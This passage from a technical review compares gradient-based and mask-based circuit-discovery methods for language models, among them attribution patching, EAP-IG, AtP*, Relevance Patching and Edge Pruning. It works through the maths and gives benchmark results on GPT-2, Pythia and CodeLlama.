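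*How To Do Patching Fast* derives the EAP score in another way. Let the value on an edge be $e_\alpha = e_{clean} + \alpha(e_{corr} - e_{clean})$, which is clean at $\alpha = 0$ and corrupted at $\alpha = 1$. The slope of the metric at $\alpha = 0$ equals the EAP score. EAP therefore measures how fast the metric changes as corruption begins, while exact patching measures the total change once the edge is fully corrupted.

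To build a circuit, EAP averages the absolute value of each edge's score over the prompt pairs and keeps the $k$ edges with the highest averages. Without the absolute value, positive effects on some prompts could cancel negative effects on others. The scores do not depend on $k$, so one set of scores gives circuits of every size, whereas ACDC has to repeat its whole search for each threshold.

### EAP against ACDC

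Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the indirect object, Greater-Than and Python documentation tasks, using the manual circuits as the reference. Their ROC curves plot the share of the reference circuit's edges that a method finds against the share of other edges it wrongly includes. EAP had the highest AUC on two tasks and the highest average across all three, but ACDC with KL divergence beat it on the other task.

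This result is surprising because EAP used the tasks' own metrics, and ACDC had done badly with those metrics on indirect objects and Greater-Than. Part of the difference is probably due to how the two methods treat the sign of an effect. ACDC discards negative heads when it uses a task metric, whereas EAP ranks edges by absolute value and can keep those with a strong effect in either direction. On indirect objects, Syed and colleagues found that edges from the heads that copy the right name mostly had negative scores, because corrupting them lowers the logit difference, while edges from negative heads mostly had positive scores.

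A method with a good ROC curve can still include many wrong edges. In the encoding used by Conmy and colleagues, the manual circuit for indirect objects has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the total. Suppose a method finds 80% of them and wrongly includes 5% of the others. Its point on the ROC curve looks good, but its circuit contains about 830 correct edges and 1,600 wrong ones.

### Weak agreement with exact effects

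Syed and colleagues then tested whether EAP did well because its estimates were accurate. They used the Python documentation task, for which the model is small enough to patch every edge exactly. The estimates correlated only weakly with the exact effects, accounting for about a quarter of the variation ($R^2 = 0.27$). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531.

They read the slope of 0.531 as a sign that EAP makes edges look about twice as important as they are, but the slope doesn't show this in general. The slope of an ordinary least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies that the estimates and the exact effects have almost the same standard deviation. EAP got many individual edges wrong, but not by a uniform factor of two.

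Attribution patching overestimated the outliers that Syed and colleagues examined, all of which were edges from the model's embeddings. When they moved one of these edges gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the logit difference followed a curve that bent downwards, so a straight line along the initial slope ended up too high. They suspect that a blend of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model. Nanda had expected the approximation to work badly at the embeddings, but he also expected it to work well for edges, because corrupting one edge is a small change.

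### How a poor estimate can find a circuit

Top-$k$ selection depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose four edges have exact effects of 2.0, 1.5, 0.02 and 0.01, and estimated effects of 0.6, 3.0, 0.1 and 0. Every estimate is badly off, but the two highest still belong to the two edges with the largest exact effects. Most edges in a model have almost no effect on a given task, so a wide gap often separates them from the important ones.

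The errors can also be concentrated in a few components. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*). A few large errors can greatly reduce $R^2$ while leaving most of the ranking intact.

Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching recovered 19 of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects on the indirect object task in GPT-2. Head 4.11 has the 7th-largest exact effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. A circuit built from the 20 highest-scoring heads would therefore omit it.

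The approximation error may even help in some cases, such as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Nanda observed that as a backup head is patched from corrupted to clean, the metric can change considerably along the way but end up near where it started, so exact patching gives the head a score near zero. Attribution patching often still flags the head, because it uses the slope at the starting point, which tends to be large. Nanda considers this an advantage, since a researcher would want to know about the head.

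Another reason for caution is that the hand-traced reference circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones, according to Conmy and colleagues. A method that found the model's true mechanism would lose points wherever the manual circuit is wrong. Syed and colleagues acknowledge this and add that no such comparison is possible for behaviours nobody has explained yet, where researchers most need an automated search.

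The 2023 comparison of EAP with ACDC also did not test the faithfulness of EAP's circuits. Hanna and colleagues later found that circuits can overlap heavily with a reference circuit and still differ in faithfulness. The comparison therefore shows that EAP recovers the circuits earlier researchers found about as well as ACDC does, or better, with a small fraction of the compute, but it does not show whether EAP's circuits account for the model's behaviour.

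### Why KL divergence gives no gradient

ACDC works best with KL divergence, but EAP cannot use it. When nothing is patched, the model's predictions do not change, so the divergence is zero. This is its minimum, where the gradient is also zero. EAP multiplies each change in activation by that gradient, so it gives every edge a score of zero.

Suppose that the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, and that a patch changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The exact divergence is

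$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.037$$

If $q$ is the patched model's probability for "Mary", the slope of the divergence is $-0.9/q + 0.1/(1-q)$. At the starting point, $q = 0.9$, the slope is $-1 + 1 = 0$. The estimate is therefore zero for every patch, however much it damages the model's output.

Syed and colleagues avoid the problem by using task metrics such as the logit difference, whose slope at the unpatched model is usually not zero. This makes EAP less general than ACDC. KL divergence applies to any behaviour, as Hanna and colleagues note, but a task metric requires the researcher to specify which answers count as right and wrong. Their variant, EAP-IG, can use KL divergence because it also takes gradients at points between the two prompts.

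### Running ACDC on what is left

Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP and ACDC together, despite titling their paper *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. EAP first discards most of the edges, then ACDC searches the rest with exact patches. ACDC can remove edges that EAP kept only because it overestimated their effects. On the Python documentation task, the combination recovered the manual circuit better than EAP alone.

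The second step takes much less compute than a full ACDC search. If EAP keeps 1,000 of GPT-2 small's edges, ACDC needs at most 1,000 tests instead of 32,491. At the speed Bhaskar and colleagues measured for ACDC, that would take about ten minutes instead of five hours.

But ACDC can only remove edges, so it cannot restore one that EAP has wrongly discarded. A researcher can reduce this risk by keeping more edges in the first step, though the second step then requires more exact tests. Kramár and colleagues use a similar two-step procedure for nodes, checking them with exact patches in order of their estimated effect. They also patch random groups of the remaining nodes to statistically limit how large an effect the estimates could have missed.

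## Repairs to the gradient estimate, 2024 to 2025

Nanda considered the main danger of attribution patching to be false negatives, which are components with large exact effects but low estimates. Kramár and colleagues searched for them in the Pythia language models and found two common causes, saturated attention and cancellation. They developed a repair for each. AtP* is attribution patching with both repairs.

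### Saturated attention

Many of the worst underestimates concerned queries and keys, the inputs that determine where a head attends. Suppose that a head at the last token chooses between "Mary" and "John". With the clean query, its raw attention scores are 6 for "Mary" and 0 for "John". With the corrupted query, they are 1 and 3. Softmax turns these into the following shares of attention for "Mary":

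$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + e^0} = 0.9975, \qquad \frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^3} = 0.1192$$

If full attention to "Mary" adds 4 to the logit difference and attention to "John" adds nothing, corrupting the query lowers the logit difference by 4 × 0.878, or about 3.5. But the softmax is almost flat on the clean prompt, so the slope of the logit difference is only 4 × 0.9975 × 0.0025, or 0.01, for the score of "Mary" and −0.01 for the score of "John". The scores change by −5 and +3, so attribution patching estimates an effect of −0.08, which is more than forty times too small.

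AtP* computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. In the example, it multiplies the change in attention, −0.878, by the gradient with respect to the attention weight, 4, and gets −3.51. The result is exact here only because everything after the softmax is linear. In a real model, the later layers still add some error.

For queries, the repair combines the corrupted queries with the clean keys, which takes about as much compute as the attention part of one forward pass. Keys are harder because each key affects the attention of every later token. On a prompt of $T$ tokens, recomputing all the attention weights for each corrupted key takes on the order of $T^3$ operations per head. But changing one key changes only one score per query, and the query's other weights keep their proportions. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first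 falls to 0.2, the other two rise to 0.48 and 0.32, still in the ratio 3 to 2. The repair therefore needs only one number per pair of tokens, which reduces the work to the order of $T^2$ operations per head. Repairing the estimate for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that use its output. Suppose that corrupting a neuron changes the metric by 2.0 directly and by −1.8 through one later layer, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −1.98, the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

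The repair, GradDrop, runs one backward pass for each of the model's $L$ layers. Each pass sets the gradient through a different layer to zero, which removes every path through that layer, and then re-estimates every component's effect. GradDrop adds up the absolute values of a component's estimates and divides by $L - 1$, because the pass that drops the component's own layer always gives zero. In a 12-layer model, dropping the later layer in the example leaves only the direct effect of 2.0, and ten of the other eleven passes give 0.02 each. The result is 2.2 / 11 = 0.2. It equals the true effect only by coincidence, but the neuron now ranks high enough for an exact test.

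Pythia-12B has 36 layers. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, GradDrop adds the equivalent of 72 forward passes per prompt pair, or about half that if the program reuses intermediate results. Plain attribution patching takes about four.

The evidence that cancellation causes these errors is mixed. Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons whose ranking GradDrop improved most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as one would expect if an indirect effect cancels most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there was between indirect paths.

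### The cost of verified recall

Kramár and colleagues compare methods by the compute needed to find the $K$ components with the largest exact effects and measure those effects. They check components in order of estimated effect, and this cost of verified recall includes the passes for the estimates and one forward pass for each component checked. If the estimates take four passes and rank nine of the ten most important components in the top 20 but the tenth in 5,000th place, finding nine takes at most 24 passes and finding all ten takes 5,004.

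They tested Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. In one set of tests the nodes were single neurons, and in another they were the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, with each token position counted separately. Most tests used a single prompt pair, because measuring the exact effect of every node takes a lot of compute. One pair was about which country Barcelona is in, with Beijing in the corrupted prompt. Another was an indirect object sentence, and a third consisted of two unrelated passages of text. They also used 120 prompt pairs for indirect objects and 100 for the choice between "a" and "an".

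The alternatives to gradients were exact patches in random order and several ways of patching groups of nodes. If only one of a million nodes had any effect, a search could find it in about 40 runs by repeatedly splitting the nodes into three groups and patching each group. But real behaviours involve many nodes, whose effects can add up or cancel within a group. Attribution patching found the important nodes with fewer passes than any of these alternatives, and the repairs improved it further. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on the pair of unrelated passages, so its success does not depend on a carefully matched corrupted prompt.

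Most of the improvement for attention nodes came from recomputing the attention weights. GradDrop found some neurons that the other methods missed, but it requires a lot of computation up front, and averaging over many prompts makes it less necessary because cancellation depends on the particular prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend full AtP* for a single prompt pair. For a set of prompts, they recommend using only the attention repair on attention nodes and plain attribution patching on neurons. AtP* did notably worse on indirect objects when they patched clean values into the corrupted prompt, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

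Counting passes understates the compute needed for edges, because the program must also multiply each sender's change by each receiver's gradient after the passes. In Pythia 2.8B, these products take more compute than the passes, even with a single node for each MLP layer. GradDrop would multiply this work by up to the number of layers, so Kramár and colleagues leave it out of their proposal for edges. Even without GradDrop, an edge-level search can show the cancelling paths separately.

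### A bound on what the screen missed

Even a repaired estimate may miss important nodes, and checking the top 1,000 provides little information about the other million. Kramár and colleagues estimate how much the remaining nodes could matter by patching random subsets of them. In each run, they patch each remaining node with a small probability $p$, such as 1%. They then use the same set of runs for every node, comparing the average effect of the runs that include it with the average of those that do not.

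A statistical test (Welch's t-test) then gives the lowest upper bound on the remaining nodes' effects that holds at a chosen level of confidence. A trial on Pythia-12B set aside the 1,024 nodes that AtP* ranked highest. On a single prompt pair where AtP* had missed an important node, the bound settled near that node's true effect fairly early. On a set of prompts where AtP* had made no large omission, the bound kept falling with more runs. Each run can use a different prompt pair, so on a set of prompts this check takes much less compute than verifying 1,024 nodes on every pair.

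The test assumes that the effects of nodes in a subset roughly add up. If pairs of nodes interact, the estimate for a node is off by $p$ times the sum of its interactions, so a smaller $p$ reduces the error. But it also means that two given nodes rarely occur in the same run, about once in 10,000 runs when $p$ is 1%. The bound therefore limits the effect of any single missed node, but two nodes that can replace each other could both have effects below it.

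In practice, researchers can rank components by their gradient estimates, check the top candidates with exact patches, and patch random subsets of the rest if a missed component would matter. For whole layers, Kramár and colleagues advise exact patching from the start, since there are few layers and the gradient is less reliable for such large changes.

Later work also uses the exact measurements to correct the remaining estimates. GUIDED-AP, the few-measurements method of Zhang and colleagues, uses the errors measured on some components to correct the estimates for others on the same prompt, because errors on a given prompt tend to be in the same direction. It also uses a component's errors on earlier prompts to correct its estimates on later ones, because a component's error tends to be similar from prompt to prompt.

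Zhang and Wang instead add the second-order term of the Taylor series, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, and treat an estimate as unreliable when this term is large relative to the first-order term. In the earlier example where an attention score rises from −4 to 2, the correction raises the estimate from 0.42 to 1.65, still less than half of the exact 3.45. For the change from 0 to 4, the second derivative at the starting point is zero, so the correction is also zero and the method does not flag the estimate, even though it is about twice the exact value.

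### EAP-IG: gradients at several points

AtP* repairs particular parts of the model. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced in the same month, March 2024, takes gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted prompts. It adapts integrated gradients, a 2017 method for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

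$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's clean and corrupted outputs, and $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The program blends the embeddings in $m$ proportions, runs the model forward and backward on each blend, and averages the gradients at each receiver.

For the attention score that rises from −4 to 2, averaging the gradient at five evenly spaced points, the last at 2, gives an estimate of 3.61, close to the exact 3.45. *What Drives Representation Steering?*, a 2026 study of how steering changes refusal, instead takes the gradient at the midpoint of each interval. This gives 3.47 in the example with the same number of passes.

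Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$ steps. The last blend is the clean prompt itself, so each prompt pair takes five forward and five backward passes, plus one forward pass on the corrupted prompt. This takes about as much compute as 16 forward passes, or four times as much as EAP, regardless of the number of edges. Three steps gave similarly faithful circuits on the three tasks they checked, but two steps gave unfaithful circuits for Greater-Than. Integrated gradients normally needs 20 to 300 steps. They suggest that it needs fewer here because the clean and corrupted prompts are so similar, or because finding a faithful circuit doesn't require an accurate integral.

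### Six tasks on GPT-2 Small

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching by faithfulness, mostly for circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges. They built each circuit greedily from the output backwards, always adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. They then removed nodes with no incoming edges, since such nodes only receive corrupted values.

| Task | Example prompt and answer | Faithfulness |
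|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | "… John gave a bottle of milk to": "Mary" | Both gradient methods level off near 0.6; exact patching passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that": "she" | Both gradient methods pass 0.8, but trail exact patching up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | "… from the year 1741 to the year 17": above 41 | EAP-IG is about 0.1 above EAP in small circuits |
| Capitals | "Tirana, the capital of": "Albania" | EAP-IG is at least 0.2 above EAP at every size |
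| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet": "are" | EAP is completely unfaithful until 1,000 edges |
| Categories | "diamonds, and other": "gems" | EAP is only halfway to full faithfulness at 2,000 edges |

EAP fails on subject–verb agreement largely because it gives too low a score to one edge, from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer. The other methods all score this edge highly. Without it, many heads in EAP's circuits have no incoming edges, and in circuits of 100 and 200 edges, removing those heads leaves nothing. Nanda had already found attribution patching unreliable at the first MLP layer, and this result shows that a single bad estimate there can ruin a whole circuit.

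Averaging gradients did not help on the indirect object task. Exact patching did much better than both gradient methods when the scores came from the logit difference, but not when they came from KL divergence. The metric can therefore matter as much as whether effects are computed exactly or estimated.

Hanna and colleagues also tested a simpler method, suggested by Nanda, which averages only the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts. It takes about as much compute as six forward passes, compared with 16 for EAP-IG, and EAP-IG did better only on subject–verb agreement. A version by Marks and colleagues, which blends the activations of one layer at a time, did about as well as EAP-IG, but the compute it needs grows with the number of layers.

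### More faithful, but not more accurate

On most tasks, EAP-IG's average error is smaller than EAP's by only a tiny fraction of the error itself. Its scores correlate better with the exact effects, with correlations above 0.8 on every task, but EAP's ranking of all the edges agrees better with the exact ranking. EAP-IG's ranking is better only among roughly the top 50 edges, but missing one of those can disconnect the circuit.

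Another reason may be that EAP-IG measures something slightly different from exact patching. It blends the whole prompt, so all activations change together, and more steps would not make its scores converge to exact patch effects.

This can be an advantage. In the earlier case where either of two components is enough for a behaviour, both have an exact effect of zero. If the behaviour's strength is $1 - (1-a)(1-b)$, where $a$ and $b$ go from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean), the gradient with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$. This is zero on the clean prompt, so EAP also gives zero. On the blended prompts $a$ and $b$ fall together, and the gradient averages 0.4 over EAP-IG's five points. EAP-IG therefore has the larger error, but only its circuit includes the two components. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 Small has backup heads for indirect objects, and EAP-IG did no better than EAP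 on that task.

### Bending the path

Zhang, Dong and colleagues argue in *EAP-GP* (2025) that the straight path between the two prompts wastes steps. In their example from the indirect object task, the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. EAP-GP uses gradient descent to choose each step, so that the model's output approaches its output on the corrupted prompt as quickly as possible. The team compared circuits of about 800 edges, 2.5% of the edges in GPT-2 Small, on an NVIDIA A40 GPU.

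| Method | Faithfulness, indirect objects | Time | Faithfulness, Greater-Than | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

EAP-IG took about four times as long as EAP, which matches the number of passes each requires. EAP-GP took nearly five times as long as EAP-IG, because it needs an extra forward and backward pass to find each point on its path. The slower methods improved results on the indirect-object task but gained little on Greater-Than, where EAP was already at 96%. Using more than five steps sometimes lowered faithfulness.

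A later test did not reproduce the gain. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that EAP-GP did worse than EAP-IG on the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, in both a standard and an adversarially trained model. On the indirect-object task in the standard model, the area under the faithfulness curve was −0.97 for EAP-GP and 0.87 for EAP-IG. EAP-GP still did worse when the circuits were built greedily to keep them connected. One possible weakness is that every step of EAP-GP has the same length, so the path may not end at the corrupted prompt.

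*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes another path method, CEAP, whose circuits for a task overlap more with one another than those of EAP-IG but are not consistently more faithful. The paper attributes this to a mismatch that affects all path methods. Their scores come from a model moving smoothly between two prompts, but a faithfulness test corrupts thousands of edges at once and puts the model in a state that was never on the path. A better path may therefore improve the scores without improving the circuit. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) includes EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP alongside other kinds of search, so that users can check whether different methods find the same circuit.

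### Changing the backward pass

Some methods compute a different gradient instead of more gradients. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The method, Relevance Patching, treats certain quantities as constants during the backward pass, including the attention weights and the factor by which layer normalisation rescales the residual stream. It needs no more passes than attribution patching.

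The rule for activation functions illustrates the difference. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, which multiplies an input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. At $x = -0.75$ the curve is at its lowest point, so the gradient is almost zero. Moving $x$ to 1 raises the neuron's output by 1.01, but the gradient predicts a change of about 0.001. Relevance Patching treats $\Phi(x)$ as constant and uses a slope of 0.227, which predicts a change of 0.40. This is still too low, but large enough that the neuron no longer looks irrelevant.

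Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and Relevance Patching with exact patching on 100 indirect object prompts in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for Relevance Patching. The gains were also large for the residual stream, where layer normalisation had made Nanda's estimates inaccurate, but smaller for attention outputs. The comparison did not cover queries and keys, where Kramár and colleagues had found many of the worst errors. Relevance Patching would have a different problem there, because it treats attention weights as constant and so would miss any effect that comes from changing where a head attends.

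When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the method to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in a small Pythia model, the circuits were about as faithful as those found by integrated gradients with ten steps, and the search took a fraction of the compute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a version of the method to score connections between neurons on the same kind of task. This version reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, a tenth of the candidates, and did better than the integrated-gradient methods in the comparison. However, researchers have to choose suitable rules for each model architecture.

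Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) keep the gradient through attention but change it. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, they describe a problem they call attention self-repair. Suppose that a head splits its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information. If the score of one token falls, softmax shifts its attention to the other and the head's output stays the same. The gradient for each score is

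$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k (g_j - g_k)$$

where $z$ is the model's output, $a_j$ the attention score of token $j$, $s_j$ its attention weight, and $g_j$ the gradient with respect to that weight. If the two tokens that receive attention have the same $g$, the terms cancel and the gradient disappears. Edin and colleagues found between 65 and 1,200 such cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset.

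Exact patching of a single score also shows no effect in these cases, so approximating it more closely would not help. Edin and colleagues aim instead to estimate what would happen if several scores changed together. Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), recomputes the softmax in the backward pass at a temperature of 2, which spreads attention more evenly. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, the third token's share of attention rises from 0.3% to 4%. If that token carries different information, the gradient for the other two no longer vanishes.

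GIM also treats the scaling in layer normalisation as constant and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If $Q = 4X$ and $K = 5X$, the product $QK$ is 180 at $X = 3$. Setting $X$ to zero reduces the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the change once through $Q$ and once through $K$. Halving gives the correct value in this example, though Edin and colleagues call it too coarse for a component that affects $Q$ and $K$ to different degrees.

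On a benchmark of several models and tasks, GIM averaged 2.13 for preserving task performance, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG. The two methods scored similarly on a second measure, which scores how closely circuits match the full model's behaviour. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is mainly better at distinguishing components that help the model from those that hinder it. They also acknowledge that assuming all interacting attention scores change together may be wrong for some inputs and models.

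All these methods still need a corrupted prompt, and the choice of prompt can change the circuit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, avoid this by taking gradients with respect to the model's weights on several paraphrases of each clean prompt and looking for directions that recur across the prompts. They score attention heads and MLP weight matrices by how strongly each contributes to those directions. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, the rankings were comparable to or better than those of the EAP family. The method ranks components, not edges. The comparison measured how quickly performance fell as the top-ranked components received corrupted values, so it tested whether these components are necessary, but not whether they can produce the behaviour while the rest of the model is corrupted.

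## Learned masks, 2024 to 2025

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in June 2024, selects a circuit's edges by gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks. It keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only one mask per edge, which determines whether that edge stays in the circuit. It adjusts all the masks together, whereas gradient methods fix each edge's score before the circuit's other edges are known, and ACDC never restores an edge it has removed.

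Researchers had trained masks before, but for whole nodes. Conmy and colleagues tested one such method and found it worse than ACDC.

### One trainable number per edge

The mask $z_{ji}$ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls the edge from node $j$ to node $i$. The input to node $i$ is

$$x_i = \sum_j \left[ z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \right]$$

where $y_j$ is the sender's output in the current run on the clean prompt, and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output when the full model runs on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 leaves the edge intact, and a mask of 0 patches it exactly as ACDC would. Values in between blend the two, which makes it possible to compute a gradient for each mask.

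That gradient is $(y_j - \tilde{y}_j) \cdot \nabla_{x_i} L$, which is the edge's EAP score with the sign reversed. But EAP computes it once, in the intact model, while Edge Pruning recomputes it at every training step, with many other edges already partly corrupted. This matters in the earlier case where either of two components, $a$ and $b$, is enough on its own and EAP scores both at zero. Once training has lowered $b$ to 0.2, the gradient for $a$, which is $1 - b$, rises to 0.8, and removing $a$ as well would increase the loss.

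The loss has two parts, the KL divergence between the full and the masked model's predictions and a penalty for keeping too many edges:

$$L = D_{KL} + \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

Here $s$ is the share of edges removed so far and $t$ is its target, which rises from zero over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps. Training also adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, increasing the pressure to remove edges while $s$ is below $t$.

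The masks have to end up close to 0 or 1, because an edge with a mask in between is neither in the circuit nor out of it. To push them there, the program draws every mask at random at each step from a distribution with one trainable parameter, $\log \alpha$. It stretches the draw to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then clips it to between 0 and 1. If $\log \alpha$ is 0, about 95% of draws lie strictly between 0 and 1. If it is 5, the mask is exactly 1 in 98% of draws, and if it is −5, the mask is exactly 0 in 98% of draws. After training, the program rounds each mask to 0 or 1, using a threshold that makes the share of edges kept equal to the average mask value.

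Training with edge masks alone tended to stall while too many edges remained. Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each node, which can switch off all of the node's outgoing edges at once.

### Why edge masks need so much memory

With edge masks, one head may receive the clean output of an earlier head while another receives the corrupted output, so the two can't share a single residual stream. Edge Pruning therefore keeps the outputs of all earlier nodes in a list and combines them into a separate input for each node.

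In GPT-2 Small, this list grows to 157 vectors per token, compared with one for the ordinary stream. For a batch of 32 prompts of 64 tokens, the size that Bhaskar and colleagues used, the list takes up about 1 gigabyte at 32-bit precision, and the ordinary stream about 6 megabytes. The corrupted run needs its own list, and the backward pass needs further intermediate results. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) report that Edge Pruning's memory use peaks at 33.4 gigabytes, for a model whose weights take up about half a gigabyte.

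### Three methods on one GPU

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, using prompts from 30 sentence templates and one H100 GPU. Each circuit kept about 3.4% of the model's edges. They measured KL divergence on separate test prompts, and a lower value means a more faithful circuit.

| Method | 200 examples: KL | Time | 400 examples: KL | Time | 100,000 examples: KL | Time |
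|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | 0.88 | 40,759 s | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.66 | 43 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.22 | 2,931 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

If the full model were certain of its answer, Edge Pruning's divergence of 0.25 would mean that its circuit typically gives that answer a probability of 78%. The probability would be 40% for ACDC's divergence of 0.92 and 3% for EAP's 3.47. Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so at this size only Edge Pruning found a circuit that did better than chance.

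ACDC was the slowest method but not the most faithful. Edge Pruning was much more faithful and also suits a GPU better. One Edge Pruning training step took about 0.9 seconds, compared with 0.58 seconds for an ACDC test, but each step adjusts every mask, so 3,000 steps were enough. ACDC may need more than 30,000 tests, run one after another.

Edge Pruning's running time hardly depends on the number of examples because the number of training steps is fixed. With a batch size of 32, training processes 96,000 prompts, enough to use each of 200 examples 480 times or most of 100,000 examples once. The other two methods have to process every example. At its speed on 400 examples, ACDC would take about four months to process 100,000.

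EAP's circuits did not improve with more examples, so a researcher using it could stop after 21 seconds, though the circuit would be poor. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes to find a much better one. Edge Pruning is the fastest method in the last column, but this matters little for choosing between the two because EAP does not need that many examples.

The comparison favours Edge Pruning in some ways. It scores methods on the quantity that Edge Pruning minimises, which EAP cannot use at all, though Edge Pruning's circuits also had the best logit differences. It also leaves out EAP-IG, which had come out three months earlier. Unlike EAP, Edge Pruning needs a new run for each target size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that learned masks avoid ACDC's dependence on test order but add settings such as the learning rate and penalty strength. The times in the table exclude any runs needed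 to tune these settings.

The advantage also depends on the task. The methods did about equally well on a single-template version of the indirect object task and on predicting "he" or "she" after a name, unless the circuits were very small. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that simple tasks involve few interactions between edges, so judging edges separately works well enough.

### Two circuits in CodeLlama-13B

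Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They used two versions of the prompt, one with an instruction and the other with three solved examples, and trained a separate circuit for each.

| | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
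| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit's accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the full model's on its own type of prompt, though the circuits gave the same answers as the full model on 90% and 91.25% of those prompts. The two circuits shared 653 edges, while random sets of edges of the same sizes would share less than one on average. This overlap suggests that the model handles both types of prompt in largely the same way.

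Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100s, or 47 days of GPU time. This is near the bottom of the earlier estimate for ACDC on this model, which ranged from 26 days to nearly eight years on one GPU. Edge Pruning's clearest advantage at this scale is that it can spread the work over many GPUs and finish in a day and a half.

A circuit with more than 1,000 edges is still hard to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues picked out one pair of heads. The first attends from "and" or "or" to the operand before it, and the second attends from the next operand back to the operator and takes the first head's output as input. They suspect that the pair computes the value of the expression, but did not test this.

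### Faithful circuits that may mislead

Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a circuit whose outputs match the model's perfectly can misrepresent how the model computes them. Their own runs give some reason for concern. Twelve runs on GPT-2 Small with different random seeds produced almost equally faithful circuits, but any two usually shared only 50–70% of their combined edges.

The overlap between circuits can be much smaller. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, repeated Edge Pruning on the indirect-object task with several seeds. The two least similar circuits shared 34% of their combined edges with the KL loss, but only 6% with a loss that rewarded only the right answer, although average accuracy was slightly higher with the second loss, at 98.65%. Chen and colleagues also used DiscoGP, a mask method that replaces removed edges with zeros, and added a penalty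 for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. The resulting two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both solved every prompt but shared only 96 edges, compared with about 46 expected by chance.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model contains many mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal operation. But a subgraph that can do a task when everything else is switched off is not necessarily one the model relies on. Haider and colleagues warn that training masks may create a new solution instead of finding the existing one, especially when zeros or averages replace the removed values. They consider corrupted values safer because these push the model towards a wrong answer. The Edge Pruning result suggests that corrupted values are not enough, since those runs used them too. Matching the model's full predictions narrowed the range of circuits but still left more than one.

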